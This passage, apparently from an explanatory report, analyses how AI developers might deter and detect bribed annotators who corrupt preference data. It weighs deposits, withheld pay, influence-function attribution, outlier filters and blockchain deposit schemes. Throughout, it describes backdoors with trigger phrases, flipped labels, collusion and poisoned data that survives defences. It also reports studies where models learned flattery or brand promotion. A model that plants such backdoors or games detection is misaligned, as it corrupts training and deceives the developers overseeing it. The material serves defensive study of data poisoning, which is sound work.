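| Member of that corrupt majority | 100% | 6.00 |

Huang and colleagues prove that malicious auditors lose money, but only if they vote wrongly every time. If the developer in the running example scaled these payments so that honest work on 1,000 labels earned $500, taking the $200 bribe would cost an annotator about $72. Even someone who tossed a coin for every vote would make a profit.

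The calculation also assumes that the consensus is right. Huang and colleagues consider a panel of five people, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 30% error rate if honest. They calculate an 84.7% chance that the panel gets the four correct votes it needs. Their formula actually gives about 39%, because each vote has a 0.63 probability of being correct. Honest auditors would therefore lose money for correct votes much more often than the payoff formula allows for.

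In the last two rows of the table, honest annotators lose money and corrupt ones earn the maximum. A small group can achieve this if it forms a majority on every comparison it labels. If the developer assigned three annotators to each comparison at random, a bribed annotator would be paired with two other bribed annotators only about once in 10,000 comparisons. But in TRUST's proposed labelling market, people choose their own tasks, and three to five people label each one.

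Suppose 10,000 annotators with equal deposits supply 1,000 labels each, and three of them label each comparison. The 100 bribed annotators could work in pairs and hold the majority on 50,000 comparisons, or 1.5% of the total. They could flip all of those labels and still collect full pay, while the honest third annotator would risk her deposit. Scrambled votes would not help, because the colluders could agree on their answers beforehand. Random assignment makes this much harder, although annotators could still follow a shared rule, such as favouring any response that mentions a certain company.

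### Combining labels so that lying gains little

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) change how the developer combines labels instead of how it pays for them. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. They show that existing methods are not strategyproof.

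One example involves two annotators and two possible models. Model A scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, while model B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. The first annotator values only brevity and the second only warmth. If both are honest, A has a combined value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer chooses A. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's combined value falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses B. Her own benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0.

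The proposed remedy relies on the median, the middle value in a ranked list. In the earlier example, an annotator exaggerated her preference from 6 to 8 to pull up the average. If her nine colleagues all report 4, the median is 4 whatever number she reports.

To apply this, the developer estimates from each annotator's labels how much weight she gives to every feature of a response, along with a margin of error. It takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that what an annotator can gain by misreporting is at most roughly proportional to

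$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons she labels. Here κ is not Cohen's measure. It is larger when her comparisons leave more of the possible models untested. For the same κ, four times as many labels halve the limit.

This protection reduces accuracy. With k annotators, any perfectly strategyproof method can end up with a model that gives them only 1/k of the best achievable total benefit, however much data the developer has. In the worst case, the method either follows one annotator's wishes or only ever considers the same two options. The median method avoids this by tolerating small gains from lying and by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model independently. Its remaining loss is at most roughly proportional to

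$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$$

if the comparisons cover the best model well. The first term arises because the median can differ from the average. If six annotators mildly like jokes, with a weight of 1, and four strongly dislike them, with a weight of −4, the average is −1 but the median is 1. The model would joke, although the group as a whole would prefer it not to.

The second term grows with the number of annotators unless each one labels far more data. To keep it constant when going from 100 annotators to 10,000, each person would have to provide 10,000 times as many labels. These are upper limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller, but they suggest that the method suits a small panel better than a large workforce.

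The method also leaves annotators with a reason to take a bribe. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care only about how the finished model behaves, but an outsider pays $200 for the flipped labels themselves. An annotator who refuses therefore gives up $200, even if the method is perfectly strategyproof.

The median would at least limit how much influence the outsider can buy. A hundred extreme reports among 10,000 can move it only from the 50th to about the 50.5th percentile of the honest reports. But this works only for features the developer has chosen to measure, and a backdoor's secret trigger phrase is unlikely to be one of them.

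## Tracing a fault in a trained model back to a contributor

Gold questions, audits and comparisons between annotators can miss a trigger phrase that nobody thought to look for. A developer can also wait until the trained model does something wrong and trace the fault to the training examples that caused it, and then to the people who supplied them.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this with OLMo 2, an openly published language model from the research institute AllenAI. They noticed that the model sometimes complied with harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 such prompts, it gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time. Before preference training, it had almost always refused.

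To find the cause, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text) for a harmful answer and for a refusal, and took the difference. They did the same for the preferred and rejected responses in each of the 378,341 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely their difference matched the first one. This cost about $30 in computing. The top pairs were mostly harmful requests where the label favoured complying over refusing. When they removed the top 30,000 pairs and retrained the model, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.9%, whereas removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.7%.

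Retraining a model without the suspect data gives the best evidence of whether that data caused the fault. But a developer with 10,000 annotators cannot retrain a large model once for each of them, so it has to estimate the results of retraining.

### The influence of a single label

An influence function, an idea from the statistics of the 1970s, estimates how much a model would change if one training example were missing. Let f be a measure of the fault, θ the model's parameters, n the number of training examples and ℓᵢ the model's error on example i. Removing example i changes f by approximately

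$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The last term is the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. The Hessian matrix H measures how firmly the whole dataset holds the parameters in place, so its inverse converts the pull into a movement. The first gradient, ∇f, converts that movement into a change in the fault.

If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the Venus response to the Lucifer question, the best-fitting score gap is log(73/27), or 0.995. According to the formula, removing one label for the planet response would widen the gap by 0.0370, which is very close to the 0.0377 found by refitting without that label. The estimates are much less accurate for groups of labels. Those for 20 such labels add up to 0.74, but removing all 20 widens the gap by 1.35.

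*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in simple classifiers trained on five real datasets. The summed estimates usually fell short of a group's true effect, sometimes by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. A developer comparing annotators mainly needs the ranking. But Koh and colleagues showed mathematically that the ranking is not guaranteed to be accurate in general, and their classifiers were far simpler than a language model.

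### Error rates on human feedback

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested the method on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. To imitate two kinds of biased annotator, they took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses and 4.17% to favour responses that flattered or agreed with the user. They then estimated how much each label harmed the reward model's performance on a small set of trusted comparisons.

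The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. The AUC was 0.80 in the length test and 0.71 in the flattery test, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With a cutoff that caught 80% of the flipped labels, the method also flagged about 34% of the unflipped labels in the length test and 51% in the flattery test.

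In the running example, the 100 bribed annotators flip 10,000 of the workforce's 10 million labels. At the length test's error rates, the developer would flag 8,000 of the flipped labels along with nearly 3.4 million others, so only about 1 in 420 flagged labels would be a flipped one.

The highest scores are more informative. Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original HH-RLHF labels and had human reviewers check the 100 most suspicious. The reviewers judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct and the other 15 to be ties.

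Newer methods do far better on some tests. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted harmful or backdoored examples in the training data of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, which compares internal representations and how they would need to change, filled the top ranks almost entirely with planted examples, while classic influence functions ranked hardly any of them near the top. The conditions were favourable because the poisoned models misbehaved at least 99% of the time and the planted examples closely resembled the fault.

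Ordinary data is harder to trace. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, includes examples in which a model responds properly to a harmful request. It reports that the methods often misclassified these examples as unsafe, perhaps because both kinds concern the same subjects. A contributor who wrote refusals in good faith could therefore be suspected when the model turned out to be harmful.

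The most sceptical study is *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to strengthen a small model's habit of answering one nonsense word with another. Ranking training steps by gradient size, with no information about the habit, found the contaminated steps at more than four times the rate of chance. On two of three training runs, this crude ranking matched or beat every proper attribution method. Attribution to individual responses was also unstable. For one trained model, the AUC was 0.62 in one analysis but 0.53, indistinguishable from guessing, when the analysis was repeated with freshly generated responses.

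### Outliers in the model's representations

Another group of methods looks for poisoned examples without waiting for a fault. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains the reasoning. If many poisoned examples share a trigger, the model learns to represent them similarly, so their activations lie in an unusual direction. The spectral signature method finds the direction v in which the activations vary most, and gives example i the score

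$$s_i=\big((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where aᵢ is the example's activations and ā is their average. A high score marks an outlier. Activation clustering instead splits the examples into two groups and treats the smaller as suspect. As *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out, a method that always makes two groups will find a suspicious minority even in clean data, unless it has a further rule for rejecting weak splits.

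*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters on question-and-answer data for fine-tuning a language model, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The results below are for one of the paper's four datasets. The last column follows from the paper's reported detection and accuracy figures.

| Filter | How it works | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
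| CUBE | Clusters internal representations | 100% | about 20% |
| GraCeFul | Clusters gradients | 89% | almost none |
| GradSentry | Measures how widely each example's gradient spreads | 100% | about 9% |

GraCeFul's test results look good enough to support a penalty, but every poisoned answer ended by telling the reader to click on a malicious link, which any human reviewer would have noticed. Zhao and colleagues also warn that clustering can fail when poisoned examples are very rare, and the bribed annotators corrupt only 0.1% of the data.

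A flipped preference label adds no strange text, because both responses are ordinary and only the choice between them is wrong. Min and colleagues tried two outlier detectors on their flipped labels and got AUCs between 0.53 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that training-stage defences are largely ineffective when poisoned examples look statistically normal. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues report poisoned data that survived 11 such defences, and they recommend also examining the trained model.

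### Adding up one contributor's labels

One label's score is mostly noise, but the developer can add up each annotator's scores. A consistent bias then accumulates while random errors partly cancel.

If the estimated contributions to the fault average 0 for honest labels and 1.2 for flipped labels, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is 0.80, as in the length test. If the average for flipped labels is 0.8 instead, the AUC is 0.71, as in the flattery test.

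An honest annotator's 1,000 labels then add up to 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000, or 31.6. A bribed annotator flips 100 labels. If all 100 push the model towards the fault under investigation, her total averages 120, or 3.8 standard deviations above the honest average. With the smaller difference, it averages 80, or 2.5 standard deviations above.

But the developer is testing 10,000 people, so some honest contributors will have high totals by luck. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of accusing even one honest person below 5%, the developer can allow each test a false-alarm rate of only 0.05/10,000, or 1 in 200,000. This puts the cutoff at 4.42 standard deviations, a total of about 140.

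| Cutoff, in standard deviations | Honest annotators accused, of 9,900 | Bribed annotators identified, of 100 (AUC 0.80) | Bribed annotators identified, of 100 (AUC 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 99 | 93 | 58 |
| 3.09 | 10 | 76 | 29 |
| 4.42 (corrected) | 0.05 | 27 | 3 |

More data seems to solve the problem. Over six weekly batches, the corrected test would identify nearly all the bribed annotators at the higher AUC and 96 of them at the lower one.

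But this assumes that an honest annotator's errors are independent, and they probably are not. Someone who sincerely likes longer answers will favor them every week. Suppose honest annotators' average scores per label vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.05. An annotator who chose the longer response in about 42 more comparisons per 1,000 than her colleagues would be that far from the average. The standard deviation of the totals then rises from 31.6 to 59. If the developer doesn't know this and keeps its cutoff at 140, it will accuse about 90 honest people while expecting to accuse probably none. After six batches, it would accuse about 1,300, because personal leanings accumulate just as corruption does.

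The developer can avoid these false accusations by measuring how much the totals actually vary across its workforce and setting the cutoff accordingly. But even after six batches, it would then identify only one or two of the 100 bribed annotators.

### Where the trail breaks

Some faults appear only when several people's data combine. If ten people each supplied 50 of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues tested, removing any one person's share would leave 450, still more than the 250 that were enough for a backdoor. Each person's estimated influence would be close to zero, although together they caused the fault. Systems that pay contributors by the measured change in a model's error have the same problem. Ordinary faults can have even more widely spread causes. Nautiyal cites 2026 research that found that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, came from the whole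 preference dataset, so nobody could filter out its cause without discarding much of the data.

Different tracing methods can also point to different contributors. The responses in OLMo 2's preference data came from 20 other language models, which Xiao and Aranguri treated much as a developer might treat 20 vendors. For each ranking method, they listed the four sources most over-represented among the 3,000 most suspicious pairs. The activation method's list contained two InternLM models and two Gemma models. When a language model instead judged how toxic each response was, the list contained four other models. Removing the first group's data and retraining reduced the fault to 2.3%, and removing the second group's reduced it to 3.0%, so retraining could not settle which group was to blame. The published comparison also has no run that removed four randomly chosen sources. Even the source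 with the highest share had only 1.9% of its preferred responses among the suspicious pairs, against an average of 0.8%.

It is unclear whether any of these sources was at fault. They wrote the harmful responses, but another model, GPT-4o, graded those responses and scored compliance above refusal. A penalty on the sources would not have applied to the grader.

To separate such roles, the developer needs a provenance record, which shows where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. For a preference label, the record includes the annotator's account, the time, both responses as displayed, the version of the instructions, the original choice and every later change. Without the original choice and later changes, the developer could blame annotators for a software fault like the scoring bug in UltraFeedback. If a vendor delivers labels without account numbers, the developer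 can trace a fault only as far as the vendor. Missing records also limited Nautiyal's research on attribution. The training logs contained only hashes, short codes from which nobody can recover the original text, so part of the analysis had to use newly generated responses.

A fault may also be traced only after the labelling contract has ended. Such a contract may last six weeks, but Xiao and Aranguri published their findings about a year after OLMo 2's developers had described the model. By then, a vendor would normally have paid its annotators in full and returned any deposits, so the developer could have nothing left to confiscate even if it traced the fault perfectly.

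### Honest labels that spread a fault

Even a complete and accurate trace can lead to someone who did nothing wrong. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, ICML 2026) shows how this can happen when annotators compare responses written by the model being trained.

One experiment began with a model prepared so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its responses were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by how helpful and harmless they were. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, the preferred response mentioned AI and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true in only 0.12%. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%. When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one that did not mention AI, so a preference for the word itself did not explain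 the imbalance. Yet training on these labels raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. In similar experiments, selecting the answers that a reward model scored highest increased the promotion of brands such as Tesla and Nike.

Every annotator who chose the better response followed the instructions, but an influence function would still give their labels high scores because removing them would weaken the habit. The highest totals would probably go to annotators who saw many "can you" prompts and judged them carefully.

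Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the habit into their model and leave open whether it could arise in ordinary training. The effect appeared even when such pairs made up only 5% of an otherwise normal dataset. Their test for the problem checks whether a model's responses to a prompt fall into two distinct groups with different scores. The test has an AUC of 0.74 and a false-positive rate of 56%, so a developer could not use it to rule out this explanation before blaming an annotator.

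### Removing data and taking money

Activation rankings, influence scores and outlier filters are all suitable for removing data, because removing a label by mistake costs the developer only the 50 cents it paid and costs the annotator nothing. Xiao and Aranguri removed 8% of OLMo 2's preference data without measurably harming the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions. The developer should still retrain and test the model afterwards, in case it has removed good safety examples by mistake.

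None of these methods is reliable enough to support a fine by itself. Retraining without one person's data comes closest, but it shows only that the data contributed to the fault, and honest labels can also contribute to faults.

The developer can, however, use attribution to choose whom to check. With the lowest cutoff in the table above and the higher AUC, attribution would select 192 annotators, of whom 93 are bribed. The developer could put 200 gold questions in each selected annotator's next batch and penalise anyone with 164 or fewer correct answers. Any fine would rest on the gold questions, not the influence scores. At the rates calculated earlier, this check would catch about 49 of the bribed annotators, with about a 4% chance of penalising any honest annotators. If honest annotators have the personal leanings described above, it would catch about 20 bribed annotators, with the same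 risk. The extra questions would cost around $14,000, compared with $750,000 for the whole workforce.

Testing an annotator with gold questions works only while she is still labelling and taking the bribe, and only if the questions cover the labels she corrupts. If she has left, the developer can ask experts to re-label her old work. They should check a random sample rather than the labels with the highest influence scores, because those are the most likely to look corrupt by chance.

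## Deposit systems built for training data

When an expert re-labels an annotator's old work and finds it corrupt, the developer may no longer hold any of her money to keep as a penalty. A vendor that knows her name could sue her, but nobody can sue a contributor who signed up anonymously online. Researchers have designed most deposit systems for training data around anonymous contributors.

*Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris and Waggoner, 2019) proposes systems that use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. The paper explains that such systems take deposits in advance because a smart contract can keep money it already holds but cannot make anyone pay a fine afterwards.

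### A market that pays for improvement

One of the designs suits a buyer with its own test data, such as a company or a university. The buyer puts a bounty into the contract and chooses how to measure the model's loss (its error on the test data) on a scale from 0 to 1. It divides the test data into 100 parts and publishes a hash of each, which would no longer match if the buyer later changed the data. The contract picks ten parts at random, and the buyer must reveal them immediately.

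Contributors then take turns. Each deposits 1 unit of currency and adds some data, and the model trains on it. At the end the buyer reveals the other 90 parts, and contributor t gets back her deposit plus

$$L(h_{t-1})-L(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the model after her contribution and L is its loss on those 90 parts. If she made the model worse, this amount is negative and comes out of her deposit.

Suppose the loss starts at 0.40, and Dina, Eli and Faye change it to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.30.

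| Contributor | Loss before | Loss after | Payment with a bounty of 1 | Payment with a bounty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.05 | +5.00 |
| Eli | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Faye | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.15 | +5.10 |

For larger bounties, the contract repeats the calculation once for every unit, dropping anyone whose balance has fallen below 1. Eli therefore loses 0.10 only once, and from then on Faye earns 0.05 a round for her improvement on Dina's model. A bigger bounty multiplies the reward for helping but doesn't increase Eli's loss, although he also gives up what he could have earned by helping.

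If Eli and Faye are the same person, she has damaged the model under one name and repaired it under another. She ends up 0.05 ahead with a bounty of 1, and 5.00 ahead with a bounty of 100. She would have earned the same by lowering the loss from 0.35 to 0.30 in one step, so the false name gains her nothing.

The rules also protect contributors from the buyer. A dishonest buyer could put wrong labels in the test data, join anonymously with data that matches them, and win the honest contributors' deposits. Contributors may notice this in the ten revealed parts before they risk any money. The contract never returns the unused bounty, so the buyer cannot save money by making good data look bad. In the example, 90 of the 100 units stay in the contract permanently.

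This protection is expensive. If the developer in the running example paid its $5 million wage bill through such a market, and the loss fell by 0.10 overall, the bounty would have to be $50 million. The developer could waste less by choosing a measure of loss that it expected to fall much further. It would still have to train 10,000 successive versions of the model to pay each annotator separately.

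A more serious weakness is that corruption goes unpunished if the test data does not reveal it. A backdoor whose trigger phrase never appears in the test data leaves the loss unchanged, so the contributor gets her whole deposit back and keeps the bribe. She also earns a reward if she mixes the poisoned labels with useful ones. The ten parts that reassure honest contributors may also help her work out which subjects the test covers.

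### Using the model to check its own data

The other design, which Harris and Waggoner call "deposit, refund, take", needs no test data. It starts with a model that already gets most answers right. A contributor submits an example with a label and a deposit. After a waiting period, she gets the deposit back if the model's current prediction for that example matches her label. During that period, anyone who thinks she is wrong can submit the same example with a different label, which trains the model toward that label.

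If the model does disagree, contributors who have already earned refunds can report the label and take a share of her deposit. With a deposit of d, reporter i receives

$$d\times\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of refunds that reporter i has earned and the sum counts everyone's refunds. If the deposit is $10 and the reporter has earned 30 of the 200 refunds so far, she receives $1.50. The contract does not let a contributor report her own label, but she could do it from a second account. If that account had earned 15% of all refunds, she would recover 15% of her deposit. After a longer wait, anyone can claim whatever is left, apparently including the person who lost it.

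The scheme is circular because it judges data by the predictions of a model that the data may have corrupted. Suppose a contributor tries to plant a backdoor by submitting examples that contain a trigger phrase, all with the wrong label. She loses her deposits only if the backdoor fails, because the model's predictions then differ from her labels. If it works, the model has learned to give the wrong label whenever the phrase appears, so she gets every deposit back.

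Honest people can lose money even when nobody attacks. In the Lucifer example, 73 of 100 annotators prefer the Venus response, so a well-trained model predicts that answer. The other 27 would lose their deposits for reporting what they thought. Harris and Waggoner advise contributors to avoid ambiguous data, such as the sentence "The movie is okay" when the only possible labels are happy and sad, but preference data contains many such cases. Harris and Waggoner also acknowledge that contributors may submit only labels the model already predicts. This would bias the model towards what it has already learned, and the developer would be paying for labels that teach it very little.

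### What the simulations left out

In *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, Harris (2020) simulated "deposit, refund, take" on three tasks: detecting fake news, telling running from cycling in fitness-tracker data, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. He tried three simple models (naive Bayes, nearest centroid and a single-layer perceptron) on each task. Each model first trained on 10% of the data. Two programs, one honest and one corrupt, then submitted the rest.

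| Setting | Honest program | Corrupt program |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Highest deposit it will pay, on average | 50 | 100 |
| Average time between submissions | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Wrong labels | 0.01% | 100% |
| Chance of submitting at its turn | the model's accuracy plus 15 percentage points | 100% |

Both programs could claim refunds and report bad labels after one day, and could take any unclaimed remainder after nine. On every task with every model, the honest program made a profit and the corrupt one lost money. On the film reviews, the corrupt program lost most or all of its balance. The models mostly stayed accurate, although the perceptron's accuracy on the fitness data dropped sharply several times before it recovered. Harris suggests this happened because a perceptron learns only from examples it gets wrong, so correct data reinforces it less.

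The corrupt program was an easy opponent. It flipped every label, and only about one in seven attempted submissions came from it. It did not attempt a backdoor, use a second account or build up a record of honest work before attacking. Nobody bribed it, so the results do not show whether a bribe would have covered its losses. The honest program checked the model's accuracy on a test set before submitting, although the scheme is meant for situations where nobody supplies one. Harris left much richer attackers to future work.

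Fees are also a problem. At September 2020 prices, it cost about 60 cents to add a news example that changed the cheapest model and then claim the refund, which is more than the 50 cents per label that an annotator earns in the running example.

### Accusers and validators

Other systems rely on participants to check one another. Several are designed for federated learning, in which participants train copies of a model on their own private data and share only the changes to the model. A participant with poisoned data then submits a corrupt update instead of corrupt labels.

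*BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020) lets any participant accuse another of planting a backdoor. Everyone pays a deposit and publishes a hash of each update, so nobody can later deny what they sent. The accuser runs a detection program on the accused's stored updates. If the program confirms the accusation, the accused loses their deposit and the other participants share it; otherwise, the accuser loses theirs.

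The risk of losing a deposit discourages frivolous accusations, but it probably discourages well-founded ones too. Suppose 100 people each deposit the same amount, and any forfeited deposit is split equally among the other 99. A successful accuser gains 1/99 of a deposit and an unsuccessful one loses a whole deposit, so accusing someone pays only if the accuser is more than 99% sure.

The detection program was not very reliable. It has to be given the trigger and the intended mistake. In the experiments, attackers tried to make an image model mistake dogs for horses when a small plus sign appeared in the corner. The program replays the training, finds the parts of the model that matter most to the backdoor, and ranks participants by how much they changed those parts. With 10 attackers among 100 participants whose data was similar, the top ten were all attackers. When participants held different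 mixtures of images, only four of the top ten were.

If a developer took the deposits of those ten, it would penalise 40% of attackers and 6.7% of honest participants. The penalty would have to be $600 to deter someone from taking a $200 bribe, and an honest participant would lose $40 on average. Honest participants with unusual data risk being penalised, as do honest annotators with unusual tastes.

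In Yu, Chen and colleagues' *iDML* (2023), one device pays another to improve its model, and validators vote on whether to accept each change. The helper and the validators all put down deposits. The validators compare the model's accuracy before and after the change, and approve it if accuracy has risen or has fallen by no more than a set tolerance. If most of them reject it, the helper loses an amount equal to the promised payment. Validators who voted with the minority also lose money.

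Yu and colleagues simulated 50 devices, with 10 attackers who flipped the labels on their images. Each attacker started with a deposit of 200 tokens. At first the attackers held back the models' accuracy almost as much as they did without the scheme, but once penalties had pushed their deposits below 100, the system excluded them and accuracy recovered. The simulated attackers never changed their behaviour to avoid a loss, so the experiment showed that penalties can exclude attackers over time but did not test whether they deter them. Harris's simulations have the same limitation.

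A penalty equal to the payment may also be too small, since in the running example it would be $500 per batch and deterrence requires $741. The validators check only accuracy, and a backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do harm while staying within the tolerance, which was three percentage points in the attack experiment. They also acknowledge that the system cannot stop attackers who act as both helpers and validators. Each exchange cost about $10 in fees on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2023, but less than 3 cents on the Polygon blockchain.

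### Later designs

Judging contributions together saves work but can punish innocent people. *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which voters accept or reject the combined update from a randomly chosen group. If they reject it, everyone in the group loses money, including members whose own updates were good. When one participant in ten is malicious and each group has ten members, an honest member has at least one attacker in her group about 61% of the time.

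FLock, a company that partly funded that research, builds on the same approach. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it to fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter language model with eight simulated government agencies. They report that backdoor attacks succeeded 68% less often than against the baseline. The model is much larger than those in the earlier experiments, but because the agencies were simulated, the results cannot establish whether the threat of losing a deposit would deter a real attacker.

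*Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism* (Kader, Kang and Seneviratne, 2024) adapts Harris and Waggoner's ideas to reports of spam websites. The system retrains the model with each contributor's data and tests it on a fixed dataset. A contributor whose data raises accuracy from 83% to 84% earns 1.2% of her deposit. If accuracy falls at all, she loses the whole deposit, even if she meant well. To expect a profit at those odds, she needs to be almost 99% sure that her data will help. Honest contributors made money in the simulation, but Kader and colleagues had given them data chosen to perform better than the base dataset, which partly guaranteed that result.

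Two other designs are more cautious about penalising bad data. *MAGNET* (2026) holds new training data while notaries, who have also put down deposits, check it and others can challenge it. The contributor is paid only if the data passes, and the penalty for bad data depends on how serious the fault is. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) takes 10% to 30% of a deposit for faults that anyone can prove, such as an invalid cryptographic proof. Poor-quality contributions only reduce a participant's future rewards.

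Real training runs have also used penalties. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on answers to maths and coding problems. Volunteers' computers generated the answers with copies of the model. Validators checked whether each computer had run the right model on its assigned problems, and invalid work carried a penalty. Such checks have a correct result that anyone can recalculate, unlike an annotator's opinion of two responses. It is unclear whether any system in use has confiscated a deposit because someone supplied bad training data.

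### How long to hold the money

A deposit is useless if the contributor can withdraw it before anyone has checked her work. CodeHawks' *No Slashing Mechanism Allows Malicious Oracles to Exit Without Consequences*, from a 2024 audit contest, describes this flaw in Swan, a set of smart contracts from the company Dria. Operators deposit tokens for the right to run language models and answer requests. An operator could give false answers, collect the fees and immediately withdraw the entire deposit. The contest's judge accepted the finding as valid, with medium severity. The report recommends a rule for confiscating deposits and a withdrawal delay of perhaps seven days, during which others can raise objections. Swan's operators did not supply training data, but a deposit for annotators with the same flaw would fail in the same way.

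Harris and Waggoner also suggest a lock-up period of at least a week. That gives a developer time to score gold questions and re-label a sample of the batch, but many faults become visible only after training. Desai and colleagues designed their system to punish attackers whose backdoors are discovered later, yet it returns the deposits when training ends. The explanation for OLMo 2's fault came about a year after the model's release.

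Holding every deposit for a year would be hard on annotators. An annotator who completed one batch a week, with $741 held back or deposited for each, would have $38,532 locked up by the end of the year but would have earned only $26,000. If borrowing costs her 20% a year, a one-year lock-up costs her about $148 per batch, compared with $2.85 for a one-week lock-up.

The deposit would also have to be larger for corruption that gold questions and audits miss, because the developer could penalize the annotator only if it found the corruption later. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of tracing such a fault to the right annotator within a year, and never blames an innocent one. Deterring the $200 bribe would then take a penalty of $2,000 per batch. At the same interest rate, locking up a $2,000 deposit for a year would cost an honest annotator $400, twice the bribe.

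Vendors can bear this cost more easily, since a company can usually borrow more cheaply than its annotators can. A developer could release the annotators' money after a week or two and hold back part of the vendor's fee for a year. The vendor would then have a reason to check its annotators carefully, though it could lose money over a fault it had no way to detect.

### One person with several accounts

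Harris and Waggoner's market removes the profit from damaging and repairing a model under two names, but an annotator can still use false names to weaken the tests. Suppose a bribed annotator spreads her 1,000 labels over ten accounts, so that each one gets only five of the 50 gold questions. If the developer fails accounts with two or fewer correct answers, it still penalises just under 1% of honest accounts but catches only 4.4% of corrupt ones. If the penalty shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, to about $74 per account, taking the bribe raises her total expected loss by just $26, compared with $200 when she used one account.

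The developer can prevent this by putting the full $741 at risk for every account, however few labels it supplies. Using ten accounts would then raise her expected loss by about $260, more than the bribe. But the same rule would drive away honest people who want to label only a few comparisons a week.

False names also let a penalised annotator start again. She loses nothing when her account is closed if she can open another, so the developer should not count lost future work as part of the penalty unless it can recognise her when she returns. A deposit is more robust because every new account requires a new one. Vendors can also look for accounts that share bank details, a check that designers of anonymous systems cannot rely on.

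Where participants check each other's work, one person can be both worker and checker. The CodeHawks finding describes an operator who approves their own false answers from a second account and then withdraws both deposits. FLock gives validators with larger deposits more influence over the scores, so splitting a deposit among several accounts gains nothing, but a rich attacker has more influence than a poor one. Blocking every such trick with one rule is difficult. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025), which studies deposits that back several blockchain services at once, describes a slashing rule that removes the incentive for one kind of false identity but not for another.

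### Withheld pay

An annotator who cannot afford a deposit can build one from her wages if the developer withholds part of her pay until the lock-up period ends.

One batch's pay is less than the $741 penalty, but pay withheld over a six-week contract can serve as a single penalty covering several batches. Suppose the developer still tests every batch but settles up at the end, and an annotator who has failed any of the six tests loses all the withheld pay. A bribed annotator collects $1,200 in bribes and fails at least once 86% of the time, compared with 6% for an honest one. The minimum penalty is then about $1,496, so withholding three weeks' pay is enough and nobody has to put down a deposit. However, an honest annotator expects to lose about $88 over the six weeks, roughly twice as much as with a separate $741 penalty for each batch.

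Withheld pay gives little protection at first because the developer does not yet owe a new annotator much. An annotator who takes the bribe in her first week and then leaves risks only that week's pay, which is less than the bribe. The developer could keep first-week labels out of training until the annotator completes a second batch, so that outsiders would have no reason to bribe someone who leaves after a week. The rule also helps against people who return under new names, since each new account goes through the same probation.

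Withheld pay also requires annotators to trust the company that holds it. A developer or vendor that keeps forfeited pay saves money every time it finds an annotator at fault, and it may run out of money before it pays the honest ones. Harris and Waggoner's contract avoids the first problem by never returning the unused bounty to the buyer. A developer could similarly place withheld pay with an independent company and give up any claim to forfeited money. Many annotators may still find three weeks without wages as hard as raising a deposit, and the law may limit how much an employer can deduct.

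## Which evidence can trigger a penalty

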